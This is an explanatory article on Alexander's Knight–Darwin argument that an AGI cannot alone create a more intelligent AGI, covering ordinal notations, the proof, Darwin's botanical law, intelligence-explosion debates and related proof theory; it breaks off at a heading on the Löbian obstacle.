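# Alexander's Knight–Darwin argument that an AGI cannot create a more intelligent AGI alone

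## The question, Darwin's law and the ordinal numbers

The Knight–Darwin argument in mathematical logic concerns whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can create a more intelligent one by itself. An AGI here is a system able to attempt any reasonable, well-defined task. The logician Samuel Allen Alexander developed the argument in papers from 2019 and 2020. It is named after the botanical principle that no line of organisms can reproduce forever from single parents without an occasional cross.

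*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) argues that an AGI cannot create a more intelligent AGI without outside help. The argument covers idealized machines and one theoretical kind of intelligence. It concerns an AGI that creates another when both are truthful, meaning that everything they count as known is true. Alexander proved that if the creator knows its creation's program code and knows that its creation is truthful, the creator must score higher on a scale built from the ordinal numbers, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so a line of AGIs that each create the next under these conditions must end. The theorem does not limit an AGI that builds a successor without knowing it to be truthful, or that writes only part of the successor's code. A successor may also be much faster than its creator while ranking below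 it.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician Irving John Good gave the question its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected that after the first ultraintelligent machine, such machines would design all the later ones. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that the machine could design better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind.

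The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, whose account Alexander cites, defined an intelligence explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) as rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond the human level. He distinguished it from a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources. If a whole simulated world runs faster, including its inhabitants, they notice no change and think no better than before. Hutter also took seriously the possibility that intelligence has a ceiling. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, for example, no player could behave more intelligently than one following an optimal strategy. Hutter imagined a society of interacting agents building the next generation, whereas Good's sentence describes a single machine doing the design, which is the case Alexander's theorem applies to.

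Other sceptics have often questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent notion, or denied that machines will reach the human level soon. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputed the assumption that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, hardware capacity kept doubling steadily only because ever more labour and capital made up for an eighteen-fold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research. Evidence of this sort could show that an intelligence explosion would be slow or short, but not that a machine is unable to design a better one. Alexander reasons only from what one machine would know about another that it had built, and uses no facts about hardware or research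 budgets.

Researchers still study the intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence and a forecasting model from 2026.

### Alexander's papers and their reception

The argument grew out of work on a single machine. Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) considered a machine that knows basic logic and arithmetic and knows nothing false. Such a machine can know that it knows nothing false, or know its own Gödel number (a whole number that encodes its program), but not both. Alexander's 2013 dissertation at Ohio State University, *The theory of several knowing machines*, studied machines that know things about one another. It contained a weaker version of the later claim that there is no infinite sequence of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the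 next. A short 2018 article (abstract on PhilPeople) applied a similar idea to simulated civilizations, arguing that the mathematics such a civilization records is either untrustworthy or weaker than that of the simulation's designers.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gave the full proof in the notation of formal logic. The 2020 paper, for the AGI-20 conference, retold the proof for a general audience and added the extended comparison with biology.

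Alexander's tone changed between the 2019 and 2020 papers, though both use the same theorem and assume that a lone creator knows its creation's code. The later paper makes more of the case where the creator is not alone. In 2019 Alexander offered the results as evidence against an intelligence explosion, and wrote that they seemed to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility, even for readers who reject the ordinal scale as a measure of intelligence. Elsewhere in that paper Alexander makes the milder claim that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion, and mentions collaboration between designers only in the last paragraph, as an exception. The 2020 paper has collaboration in its subtitle. In it, Alexander writes that the results might suggest scepticism "at first glance", then points to a loophole in which two AGIs each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from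 each other.

There is little published criticism of the argument. Alexander himself raised most of the objections in order to answer them, such as whether the scale has anything to do with intelligence and whether an AGI could print a copy of itself. The lack of replies is weak evidence for or against the argument. A logician can check the proof in an afternoon, and a critic would more likely dispute the informal step from idealized machines to real ones.

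### The law in botany

Many plants are hermaphrodites, with male and female organs in the same flower, and could in principle fertilise themselves generation after generation. The horticulturist Andrew Knight, reporting experiments on plant fertilisation in 1799, concluded that nature intended neighbouring plants of the same species to cross. Charles Darwin went further in the 1859 edition of *On the Origin of Species*, writing that "no organic being self-fertilises itself for an eternity of generations" (text from Darwin Online). He added that a cross with another individual was occasionally indispensable, perhaps at very long intervals.

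Darwin wrote that the facts inclined him to believe this law. Breeders agreed that crosses give offspring vigour and fertility and that close interbreeding reduces both. The law would also explain why many flowers leave their reproductive organs exposed to wet weather, which is bad for fertilisation, because the same opening lets in pollen from other plants. In the 1869 edition, Darwin changed "eternity" to "perpetuity" and removed an aside in which he admitted that he was utterly ignorant of the law's meaning.

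Darwin then studied cross- and self-fertilisation by experiment. His book on the subject, published on 10 November 1876, was the result of a decade-long project, according to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Cross and self fertilisation*. He controlled the pollination of plants from more than 60 species, raised crossed and self-fertilised offspring, and compared their growth. In most species the self-fertilised plants did worse on most of the traits he measured. This is strong evidence that self-fertilisation is harmful, but much weaker evidence that a self-fertilising line must eventually die out, because no experimenter can follow a line for more than a limited number of generations.

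Darwin's son Francis, a botanist, reviewed the law's history in a note in *Nature* in 1898. He found no place where Knight had stated the law in its strong form. The German botanist Hermann Müller had credited Knight with the strong form, probably after reading a loose paraphrase by Charles Darwin. Charles Darwin himself knew of a few plants that seemed always to fertilise themselves. Francis preferred his father's later wording, that nature "abhors perpetual self-fertilisation", and read it as describing a very general tendency.

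Biologists today would also call it a tendency. Most animal and plant lineages that have given up sex appear to be young in evolutionary terms, which fits Darwin's idea. The best-known possible exceptions are the bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals. Nobody has confirmed a male, and many biologists believe they have lived without ordinary sex for tens of millions of years. This is disputed, since bdelloid genomes contain many genes that came from bacteria, fungi and plants, and some genetic studies point to exchange between individuals. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, but they also pick up genes from one another, so Alexander remarks that even they occasionally have more than one parent. If exchanging genes counts as parenthood, it is hard to see what observation would count against the law.

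Alexander's formulation of the law rules out an infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the lone parent of the next. Every lineage anyone could observe is finite, so no observation could refute the law, and if life on Earth ever ends, the law holds trivially. It has content only if one imagines life going on forever. In a 2013 paper on biology, also listed on PhilPeople, Alexander argued that Darwin sometimes made that simplifying assumption. The theorem about AGIs takes only its form from the botanical law, so discoveries about rotifers cannot strengthen or weaken it.

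### A machine in an empty room

Alexander imagines a machine alone in an empty room, whereas researchers who try to measure machine intelligence usually imagine a system that acts in some environment and collects rewards. Someone orders the machine to state every fact it knows in a certain formal language, then cuts off its senses and leaves it to carry on forever. In the example from Alexander's 2011 paper, the list might begin with 1 + 1 = 2, the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and the fact that the machine knows that 1 + 1 = 2. For the argument, the machine knows a fact if and only if the fact would appear somewhere on this list.

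Alexander calls such a system a mechanical knowing agent when its list has these properties:

- Everything on the list is true. This is what "truthful" means.
- The list is closed under deduction. If it contains A and also "A implies B", it contains B.
- A computer program could print the list. This is what "mechanical" means. An AGI that runs on a computer and receives nothing from outside should satisfy it, since its own program produces the list.

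Closure under deduction is the most drastic of these idealizations. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows everything that follows from them, however long the proof. This ignores speed and memory, so a system that needs a second to prove a theorem counts as equal to one that needs a century. Alexander defends the idealization by citing the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who compared such simplified cases to the frictionless plane in physics.

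Real systems would often fail the test. One might print a falsehood or print nothing, and another might list A and "A implies B" but never B. Alexander concedes that there is little to say about such systems. Real systems also learn, so the same system would produce different lists at different times. He therefore runs the thought experiment at a chosen moment, so that the list reflects the system as it was then.

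### Ordinal numbers

We use whole numbers to count things and to give a thing's position in a row. Ordinal numbers extend the second use to positions that come after infinitely many others.

The first ordinals are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with 0 for the position at the front of the row. These positions have no last member, but one can still put something after all of them. Its position is ω (the Greek letter omega), the first ordinal greater than every finite number. The next positions are ω+1, ω+2 and so on. After all of those comes ω·2, and more ordinals follow it.

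A simple example of such a row is all the even numbers followed by all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, ..., 1, 3, 5, .... Each even number has a finite position. The number 1 has infinitely many numbers before it and is at position ω, while 3 is at ω+1 and 5 is at ω+2. An extra item placed after the whole row would be at ω·2.

A descent from ω moves repeatedly to a smaller ordinal. There is no ordinal immediately below ω, because there is no largest finite number, so the first move must jump to some finite number n. From n, at most n more moves are possible before the descent reaches 0, so the whole descent takes at most n + 1 moves. Every descent from ω is therefore finite, but n can be as large as we like, so no number fixed in advance bounds the length of every descent.

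The same thing happens higher up, with more choices along the way. One descent from ω·2 runs

ω·2 > ω+3 > ω+2 > ω+1 > ω > 5 > 4 > 3 > 2 > 1 > 0.

The first move limited how long the descent could stay at or above ω, and the move from ω to 5 limited how long it could continue after that. In general, a descent that jumps from ω·2 to ω+n and later from ω to m takes at most n + m + 2 moves, which is ten in this example.

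Every descending sequence of ordinals must end, however large the ordinals are. Ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a smallest member. If a descent never ended, the ordinals in it would have a smallest member, but the next ordinal in the descent would be smaller, which is a contradiction. Mathematicians call an ordering with no endless descent well-founded.

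Alexander's scale uses ordinals, which cannot decrease forever, so a line of AGIs in which each scores lower than its creator must end. If the scale used fractions, the line could continue without end, because a sequence such as 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... decreases forever without going below zero.

A line of lone creations must eventually stop, but the theorem allows it to last a trillion generations, with each machine faster and more useful than the one that built it. Alexander compares the situation to the hydra game of the mathematicians Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris, in which a many-headed monster seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

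## Measuring intelligence by the ordinals a machine can name

The ordinal scale grew out of an attempt to describe machines that build machines. If humans can write an AGI, and the AGI is at least as capable as humans, then it should be able to write AGIs too. Alexander looked for something simpler than an AGI that would still have this ability. "A program that prints programs" describes a machine that writes software, but that software need not include machines like itself. "A program that prints programs that print programs" adds a layer, but the same problem remains however many layers are added. He needed a class of programs whose members are exactly the programs that print members of that class.

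### Programs that name ordinals

Alexander calls a program an ordinal notation if everything it prints is also an ordinal notation. This definition avoids circularity because a program that prints nothing qualifies automatically, as it has no outputs that could fail the test. Programs that print only such programs then qualify too, and so on. Formally, the ordinal notations are the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs to the set exactly when all its outputs do. Without "smallest", the definition would leave open whether a program that prints only its own text belongs.

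Each notation names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs name. The program "End" prints nothing, so it names 0. The program "Print('End')" prints the notation for 0, so it names 1. Wrapping another Print command around a notation gives a notation for the next ordinal.

To get past the finite numbers, a program has to do the wrapping itself:

```
X = "End"
repeat forever:
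    print X
    X = "Print('" + X + "')"
```

This loop prints notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. The smallest ordinal above all of them is ω, so the loop is a notation for ω. If X starts as the text of this whole program instead of "End", the new loop prints notations for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on, so it is a notation for ω·2. Alexander continues to ω², which comes after ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal it names |
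|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | the notation for 0 | 1 |
| The loop starting from "End" | notations for 0, 1, 2, ... | ω |
| A program that prints that loop | the notation for ω | ω+1 |
| The loop starting from the notation for ω | notations for ω, ω+1, ω+2, ... | ω·2 |
| A program that keeps writing new loops | notations for ω, ω·2, ω·3, ... | ω² |

An ordinal can have many notations. For example, a loop that prints only the notations for even numbers also names ω. The system simplifies Kleene's O, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Kleene used separate rules for zero, for an ordinal that comes right after another, and for an ordinal such as ω that has no immediate predecessor. Alexander uses a single rule for all three cases.

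No program can print all the ordinal notations and nothing else. Suppose one did. All its outputs would be notations, so it would be a notation itself and would have to appear among its own outputs. But a notation names a larger ordinal than any of its outputs does, so the ordinal this program names would be larger than itself, which is impossible. A program can print every notation if it may also print other things, since it can print every possible text. The difficulty is leaving out the texts that are not notations.

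### The ordinal score

The ordinal score of a truthful agent is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal whose notation the agent knows to be a notation. An agent that can write out the looping program for ω, but does not know that the program is a notation, gets no credit for it.

Two toy agents show how the definition works, if we treat them as lists of facts and ignore deduction. Agent A knows only that the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are notations. The smallest ordinal above all the finite numbers is ω, so A scores ω. Agent B also knows that the loop for ω is a notation, so B scores ω+1. An agent that knew only this last fact would score ω+1 as well. As Alexander points out, an agent can therefore score higher than another without knowing everything the other knows.

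Deduction raises these scores. Suppose B also knows what the Print command does and that a program is a notation if all its outputs are notations. B can then deduce that a program printing the loop is a notation, which raises its score to ω+2. It can repeat this step indefinitely, so an agent whose knowledge is closed under deduction would score at least ω·2. If the agent can also use mathematical induction to reason about what a loop will print, it knows that the program for ω·2 is a notation, and its score rises further, by an amount that depends on its axioms.

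Logicians measure the strength of axiom systems in a similar way. In *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) define a theory's proof-theoretic ordinal as the smallest ordinal at least as large as the length of every simply computable ordering that the theory proves to be well-founded. *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory* (2023) states that the possible values for suitably sound and definable theories extending ACA₀, a standard system for reasoning about numbers and sets of numbers, are exactly the computable ordinals ε for which ω^ε = ε. The smallest of these is ε₀, which lies above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and every taller tower of the same kind. The proof-theoretic ordinal differs from the ordinal score, but the comparison suggests that even an agent with fairly modest axioms would score far above ω+1.

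### The case for the measure

Alexander argues that naming larger ordinals takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize. Someone who has written the programs for 0, 1 and 2 can keep adding Print commands forever without reaching ω. To reach it, they have to notice the pattern and replace the endless series of steps with a loop. Writing loops for ω·2, ω·3 and so on then becomes routine, but reaching ω² takes another idea. Alexander sets exercises that lead the reader to ε₀ and beyond, and conjectures that each leap requires more intelligence than the ones before it. Any agent that knows a technique can repeat it, so an agent can get well ahead of others that know the same technique only by inventing a new one.

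Alexander also connects naming large ordinals to a more familiar task, finding a computable function that grows very fast. The two are closely related because mathematicians have a standard way to turn notations for large ordinals into fast-growing functions. Solutions to the more familiar task range from a beginner's exponential function to constructions that only a specialist would think of.

The scale also has no top that an agent can reach. Alexander compares a measure of intelligence to a ladder. A ladder with a top rung is a poor measure, because an agent that reaches the top easily gets the same score as one that barely gets there. An infinite ladder can have the same fault if some agents can climb as high as they like. Alexander finds this fault in an earlier measure based on the natural numbers, by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. On the ordinal scale, every truthful mechanical agent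 has a limit. A program could list all the notations the agent knows to be notations, and that program would itself be a notation for exactly the agent's score. The agent cannot know that this program is a notation, because the agent's score would then have to be larger than itself.

Alexander counts this as an advantage over IQ tests, since someone can design an otherwise unintelligent algorithm to excel at any given IQ test. The advantage is limited because, although no agent can reach every rung, a programmer can put an agent on any particular rung by building in the fact that a certain program is a notation. The agent needs no creativity to use that fact. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent knows that ε₀ is an ordinal because it trusts a mathematics professor who said so. This agent gets the same credit for ε₀ as one that worked it out alone. Neither of his papers treats this as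 an objection, but it weakens the link between a high score and the abilities that are supposed to explain it.

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a system by its average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Alexander's score depends only on what a machine knows, so the two measures could rank a pair of machines in opposite orders if one knew larger ordinals and the other earned more reward.

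Alexander gives another reason for preferring ordinals to real numbers. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, while deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself. If intelligence were a real number and "significantly" meant an increase of at least 1, the designs would eventually overtake the master, because repeated increases of that size eventually exceed any real number. With ordinals, the designs could score ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on while the master stayed ahead at ω²+1.

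### Objections to calling it intelligence

Intelligence may have many dimensions, so one machine may be better in some ways and another in others. Alexander agrees that no single ranking is likely to be right, but notes that psychologists study IQ despite the same problem. In the later paper, Alexander says the score measures one type of intelligence and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" or something similar might be a better name for it.

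The comparison with IQ does not help Alexander much. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them, so equally plausible weightings could produce very different overall scores. They allow that IQ scores may correlate with some wider set of abilities in humans, but argue that high scores on such tests do not show broad ability in an AI system. They do not discuss ordinals, but the same reasoning applies, because nobody has shown that machines that know larger ordinals are generally better at other things.

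Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is also a problem for the usual account of an intelligence explosion because, as they note, intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it has a linear ordering. A critic who rejects Alexander's score because intelligence has no single scale must therefore also explain what it would mean for each machine in an explosion to be more intelligent than the one before.

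A related objection is that an agent is more than the mathematical facts it knows. The computer scientist Pei Wang (2007), in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it is often a mistake to identify an AI system with an axiomatic system. Alexander accepts the point but answers that mathematical knowledge is still an important aspect of intelligence, and that naming large ordinals is one of the tasks an AGI should be able to attempt. His answer shows that the score is relevant to an AGI, but not that it deserves more weight than a measure of any other ability.

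Alexander also accepts that the score can fall from one machine to the next while practical abilities improve, and he compares this to the hydra game. The hydra is a branching tree, and the player cuts off one head at a time. After a cut, the hydra can grow many copies of the damaged part, and more as the game goes on. Kirby and Paris assigned each hydra an ordinal that gets smaller with every cut, however many heads grow back, which is why the player always wins. In Alexander's comparison, the heads correspond to the practical abilities an observer would notice, and the ordinal corresponds to the score. But for most purposes people care about the practical abilities, and few would say that a line of machines was becoming less intelligent if each one cured more diseases than its creator.

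### Proofs that the score cannot register

Deductive closure creates a further problem, which Alexander does not discuss. An agent counts as knowing even theorems whose proofs nobody has found, so getting better at finding proofs cannot raise its score.

The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reported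 that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

An idealized agent with those axioms and Lean's rules of reasoning would have counted as knowing the Riemann hypothesis all along, so its score would have been the same on 19 November as on 21 November. Rubinstein reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. That improvement could not have changed the score either.

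A new fact may not raise a machine's score, even if it does not follow from the machine's axioms. *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) discusses the logician Georg Kreisel's theorem that, under suitable conditions, adding true sentences of a certain kind to a theory leaves its proof-theoretic ordinal unchanged. These sentences include all true statements purely about whole numbers, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind. If the hypothesis is true, adding it as an axiom to a suitable theory would not raise the theory's ordinal, even if the theory could not prove it. Kreisel's theorem is not about Alexander's score, but the two measures are similar enough to suggest that the score would often behave the same way.

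Closure also weakens the argument from creativity. A person needs ideas to get from ω to ω² and on to ε₀, but an idealized agent that starts with the usual axioms of set theory doesn't, because each step follows from the axioms. Alexander's exercises show that naming ordinals is hard for people, who find proofs slowly and miss most of them. The exercises are weaker evidence about the agents the score applies to. Such an agent's score depends mainly on the principles it starts with, which its programmer may have chosen.

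Alexander's fallback is that "intelligence" is only a name, and that he could have chosen another without affecting the mathematics. His 2019 paper states the result on endless chains without mentioning the score, so a reader who thinks the score has nothing to do with intelligence can still accept that result. But the claim that a lone AGI cannot create a more intelligent one depends on the score measuring intelligence.

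## The proof, and why the creator must know its creation is truthful

Alexander's theorem compares a truthful parent machine with the truthful child it creates. The parent scores higher because it knows the child's code and knows that the child is truthful. It can therefore write a program that names the child's score and know that this program is a notation.

### The proof step by step

In the 2020 paper, Alexander gives an informal version of the argument. Suppose that X is the parent and Y is the child.

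1. Imagine Y alone in the empty room, listing every program that it knows to be an ordinal notation. Y runs on a computer, so some program can print this list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write such a program. It writes a general simulator that prints whatever a given AGI would list, then pastes in Y's code. Call the result P.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything on the list is a notation.
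4. X therefore knows that P prints only notations. Any program that prints only notations is a notation, so X knows that P is one.
5. P names the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals named on Y's list. By definition, this is Y's score.
6. X knows that P is a notation, so X's score is greater than the ordinal P names, which is Y's score.

X never has to run P. Even if Y is far too large for X to simulate, X can easily paste one text into another and reason about the result.

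For example, suppose Y knows that the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are notations, but knows nothing about what any program prints. Y cannot deduce that any other program is a notation, so it scores ω. P prints exactly the programs on Y's list, so P names ω. X knows that P is a notation, which gives X a score of at least ω+1.

Step 3 depends on the parent's trust in the child. Without it, X could still write P and know that P prints Y's list. But for all X knew, the list might include a program that is not a notation, such as one that prints only its own text. A single such program would mean that P is not a notation and names no ordinal.

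The theorem also applies to a machine that rewrites itself, provided the old version knows in advance what the new version's code is and that the new version is truthful. The old version is the parent and the new version is the child.

### Total endorsement

The 2019 paper proves the theorem in a small formal language where every program has a number. The language can express that program y prints x, that x is a notation, and that a particular agent knows something. It has no symbols for addition or multiplication, so, as Alexander points out, the proof does not depend on the self-referential sentences that Gödel constructed from arithmetic.

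One agent totally endorses another if it meets two conditions:

- **Truthfulness.** It knows every statement of the form "if the other agent knows φ, then φ is true".
- **Code.** For every property that the language can express, it knows a program that lists exactly the numbers the other agent knows to have that property.

The second condition asks for less than the child's full code, because the parent may know a different program for each property.

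The agents must also know one axiom about notations: if everything a program prints is a notation, the program is a notation. They don't need to know what an ordinal is. Let n be a program that the parent knows to list the child's notations. The parent can then reason as follows:

```
1. If the child knows that x is a notation, x is a notation.
2. The child knows that x is a notation if and only if n prints x.
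3. So if n prints x, x is a notation.
4. So n is a notation.
```

Line 1 comes from the truthfulness condition, line 2 from the code condition, and line 4 from the axiom. Line 2 is true because the parent is truthful, so n lists the child's notations and names the child's score.

The parent relies on the child's truthfulness only in line 1, and only about notations. The parent could doubt everything the child claims about physics or history, and the theorem would still hold. But the theorem would not cover a parent that had checked only the child's practical behaviour, for example that it never damages property. Alexander adds that the parent need not know that it is itself truthful. He also notes that the converse fails, because an agent can score higher than another without knowing the other's code and truthfulness.

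### Endless chains and long ones

Alexander draws the corollary that there is no endless sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their scores would have to decrease forever, which is impossible.

The corollary sets no numerical limit on the length of a chain. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) lists results from his dissertation that show this. For any well-founded ordering of the whole numbers that a program can list, there are machines, one for each number, such that each knows the codes of all the machines and the truthfulness of every machine below it. In the usual ordering, machine 1,000,000 knows the code and truthfulness of machine 999,999, which knows those of machine 999,998, and so on down to machine 0. This chain has a million steps, and starting from a larger number gives a longer one.

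The ordering can also place one number above all the others. The machine for that number endorses every other machine, so chains that start from it can be arbitrarily long, but each chain still ends, just as every descent from ω does. Alexander reports that if the ordering is not well-founded, no such family of machines exists, provided the machines know some basic facts about ordinals.

### Why a machine cannot vouch for its own copy

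Alexander anticipated the objection that a machine can print an exact copy of itself, creating a child with the same score. If the machine knew both its own code and its own truthfulness, the theorem would require it to score higher than its copy. Their scores are equal, so the machine cannot know both its code and its truthfulness. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved this in the 1980s for suitably idealized truthful machines.

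Alexander's 2011 paper has a short proof of Reinhardt's result. Suppose a truthful machine knows that it is truthful and that program e lists everything the machine knows. A technique of Gödel's produces a sentence G that is true exactly when program e never prints G. If G were false, program e would print it, so the machine would know G. But the machine knows only truths, so G must be true. The machine knows every fact used in this argument, so it can follow the argument and come to know G. Program e then prints G, which makes G false, a contradiction.

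Alexander also constructed a truthful machine that knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful. For each number n, he wrote a set of axioms that includes the claim that program n lists everything the machine knows. This claim is false for most n, but a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that it is true for some n, because program n lists exactly what follows from the axioms that mention n. In 2000, the logician Timothy Carlson had shown that a machine can instead know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code.

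A machine like Alexander's could print a copy of itself, which could print another, and so on forever. Every copy would be truthful, and the score would never fall. The theorem allows this because no machine in the line knows that its copy is truthful. But Darwin's law forbids endless reproduction from single parents, whatever the parents know.

### A stronger child

A parent can also create a child with a higher score than its own. The following construction is not in Alexander's 2019 or 2020 papers, but it follows from his definitions.

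A truthful parent can have a language that describes programs and notations but cannot express what any agent knows. This parent also has a copy of its own code, so it can write a program P that lists every program the parent knows to be a notation. It then writes a child that has all the parent's axioms, plus the axiom that everything P lists is a notation.

The new axiom is true because the parent is truthful. The child deduces its knowledge from true axioms, so it is truthful too. It knows that P is a notation, and P names the parent's score, so the child's score is higher. For example, if the parent scores ω·2 and knows what Print does, the child scores at least ω·3.

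The parent cannot know that the new axiom is true, because no agent can know that the program listing its own notations is itself a notation. The parent knows of each program on the list that it is a notation, but it does not know the general statement that all of them are.

The child can create a still stronger child in the same way, and so on without end. Every machine in the line is truthful and writes the whole code of the next one, yet each child scores higher than its parent. The line meets all of the theorem's conditions except that the parent must know its child is truthful. Alexander's conclusion therefore depends heavily on that condition, and it need not apply to an AGI that is willing to create children it cannot know are truthful.

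The restriction on the language prevents the child from inheriting falsehoods. A parent that could talk about knowledge might know the sentence "I do not know that P is a notation", which is true of the parent but would be false of the child.

This endless rise is a poor model of an intelligence explosion because every machine uses the same trick, which takes no new ideas after the first time. The scores also have an upper bound. Since one rule generates the whole line of machines, a single program could print every notation that any of them knows, and the ordinal that program names would be at least as large as every machine's score.

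### Turing's theories and von Neumann's machines

Alan Turing studied a similar way of strengthening theories in the 1930s, which Walsh (2021) describes in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*. The method starts with a theory and adds an axiom stating that the theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the new theory is stronger. The next step adds an axiom stating that the new theory is consistent, and the process continues through infinitely many stages and beyond.

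In Turing's method, as with the stronger child, each new theory has an axiom that the previous one could not prove. But that axiom states the previous theory's consistency, which is a claim only about whole numbers, so Kreisel's theorem suggests that Turing's method would not raise an agent's ordinal score. The stronger child's axiom does raise the score, because it is about notations.

Turing showed that his method could prove any true statement that a given computer-checkable property holds for every whole number. He added that this theorem "as usual is of no value", because choosing a notation for the stages in effect assumes that the statement is true. The stronger child's axiom has a similar weakness, because it is true only if everything on the parent's list is a notation, which the child accepts without proof.

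The mathematician John von Neumann also believed that machines could build more complex machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his idea of a critical size. A machine below that size can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines as complex as itself or more so. In his design, described in the history *From Idea to Reality*, a machine reads a tape that describes a machine, builds that machine, and gives it a copy of the tape. Changes to the tape can produce offspring that perform more complex tasks than their parents.

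Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines are consistent with Alexander's theorem because von Neumann used "complexity" to mean the ability to do difficult things, and his design does not require a parent to know anything about its offspring. A random change to a machine's tape could also ruin its offspring.

### How much the parent must trust the child

Truthfulness is a strong requirement, and a creator might accept a weaker one. Logicians have studied the same choice for chains of theories by asking what each theory proves about the next.

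The most relevant result concerns Π¹₁ statements, which have the form "for every set of whole numbers, ...", where the rest of the statement refers only to numbers and to membership of the set. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ statement it proves is true. The claim that a program is a notation has this form, because it means that the program belongs to every set X that contains all programs whose outputs are all in X. Trusting a child about notations is therefore closely related to trusting it about Π¹₁ statements.

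Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no endless chain of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each theory includes ACA₀, the standard system for numbers and sets of numbers, and proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. Their proof uses Gödel's theorem instead of ordinals. They add to ACA₀ the claim that such a chain exists and show that the resulting theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so no such chain exists.

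The theory would prove its own consistency as follows. Suppose there is an endless chain T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If we remove T₀, each theory in the remaining sequence still proves the next sound. T₀ cannot prove that no such sequence exists, because that would be a false Π¹₁ statement, so T₀ is consistent with the sequence's existence. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, so T₀ and the existence of the sequence together imply that an endless chain exists. The existence of an endless chain must therefore be consistent with ACA₀.

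The result also lets us give each theory a rank, the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the theories it proves sound. A notation names an ordinal by the same rule. Pakhomov and Walsh's *Reflection Ranks via Infinitary Derivations* (2021) gives a second proof that the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for all Π¹₁-sound theories that include a system somewhat stronger than ACA₀. This is good evidence that ordinals are a natural measure of how much soundness a theory can prove, but not that they measure intelligence.

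Endless chains become possible when each theory proves something weaker about the next. The table uses two intermediate conditions, which involve Π₂ and Π₃ statements. A Π₂ statement, such as "this program halts on every input", has the form "for every number x there is a number y such that ...", where a computer can check the last part. A Π₃ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z ...".

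| What each theory proves about the next | Can the chain be endless? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes |
| Its Π₂ theorems are true | Yes |
| Its Π₃ theorems are true | Not if a program can list the chain and the first theory's Π₃ theorems are true |
| Its Π¹₁ theorems are true | Not if the theories are Π¹₁-sound and include ACA₀ |

Logicians have constructed endless descending chains of theories. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Alexander says these constructions work only in languages weaker than those an AGI would understand. Pakhomov and Walsh's results suggest a more precise answer, which is that a rich language alone does not rule out endless chains, because a theory in such a language might still prove only that the next theory is consistent.

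So an AGI that checked only that its child would never contradict itself could start an endless line of descendants. But consistency does not guarantee truth. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The known endless chains also consist of artificial theories that logicians built for the purpose. The theories mathematicians actually use form no such chains, and Walsh calls explaining this a major open problem.

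### The Löbian obstacle and automatic approval

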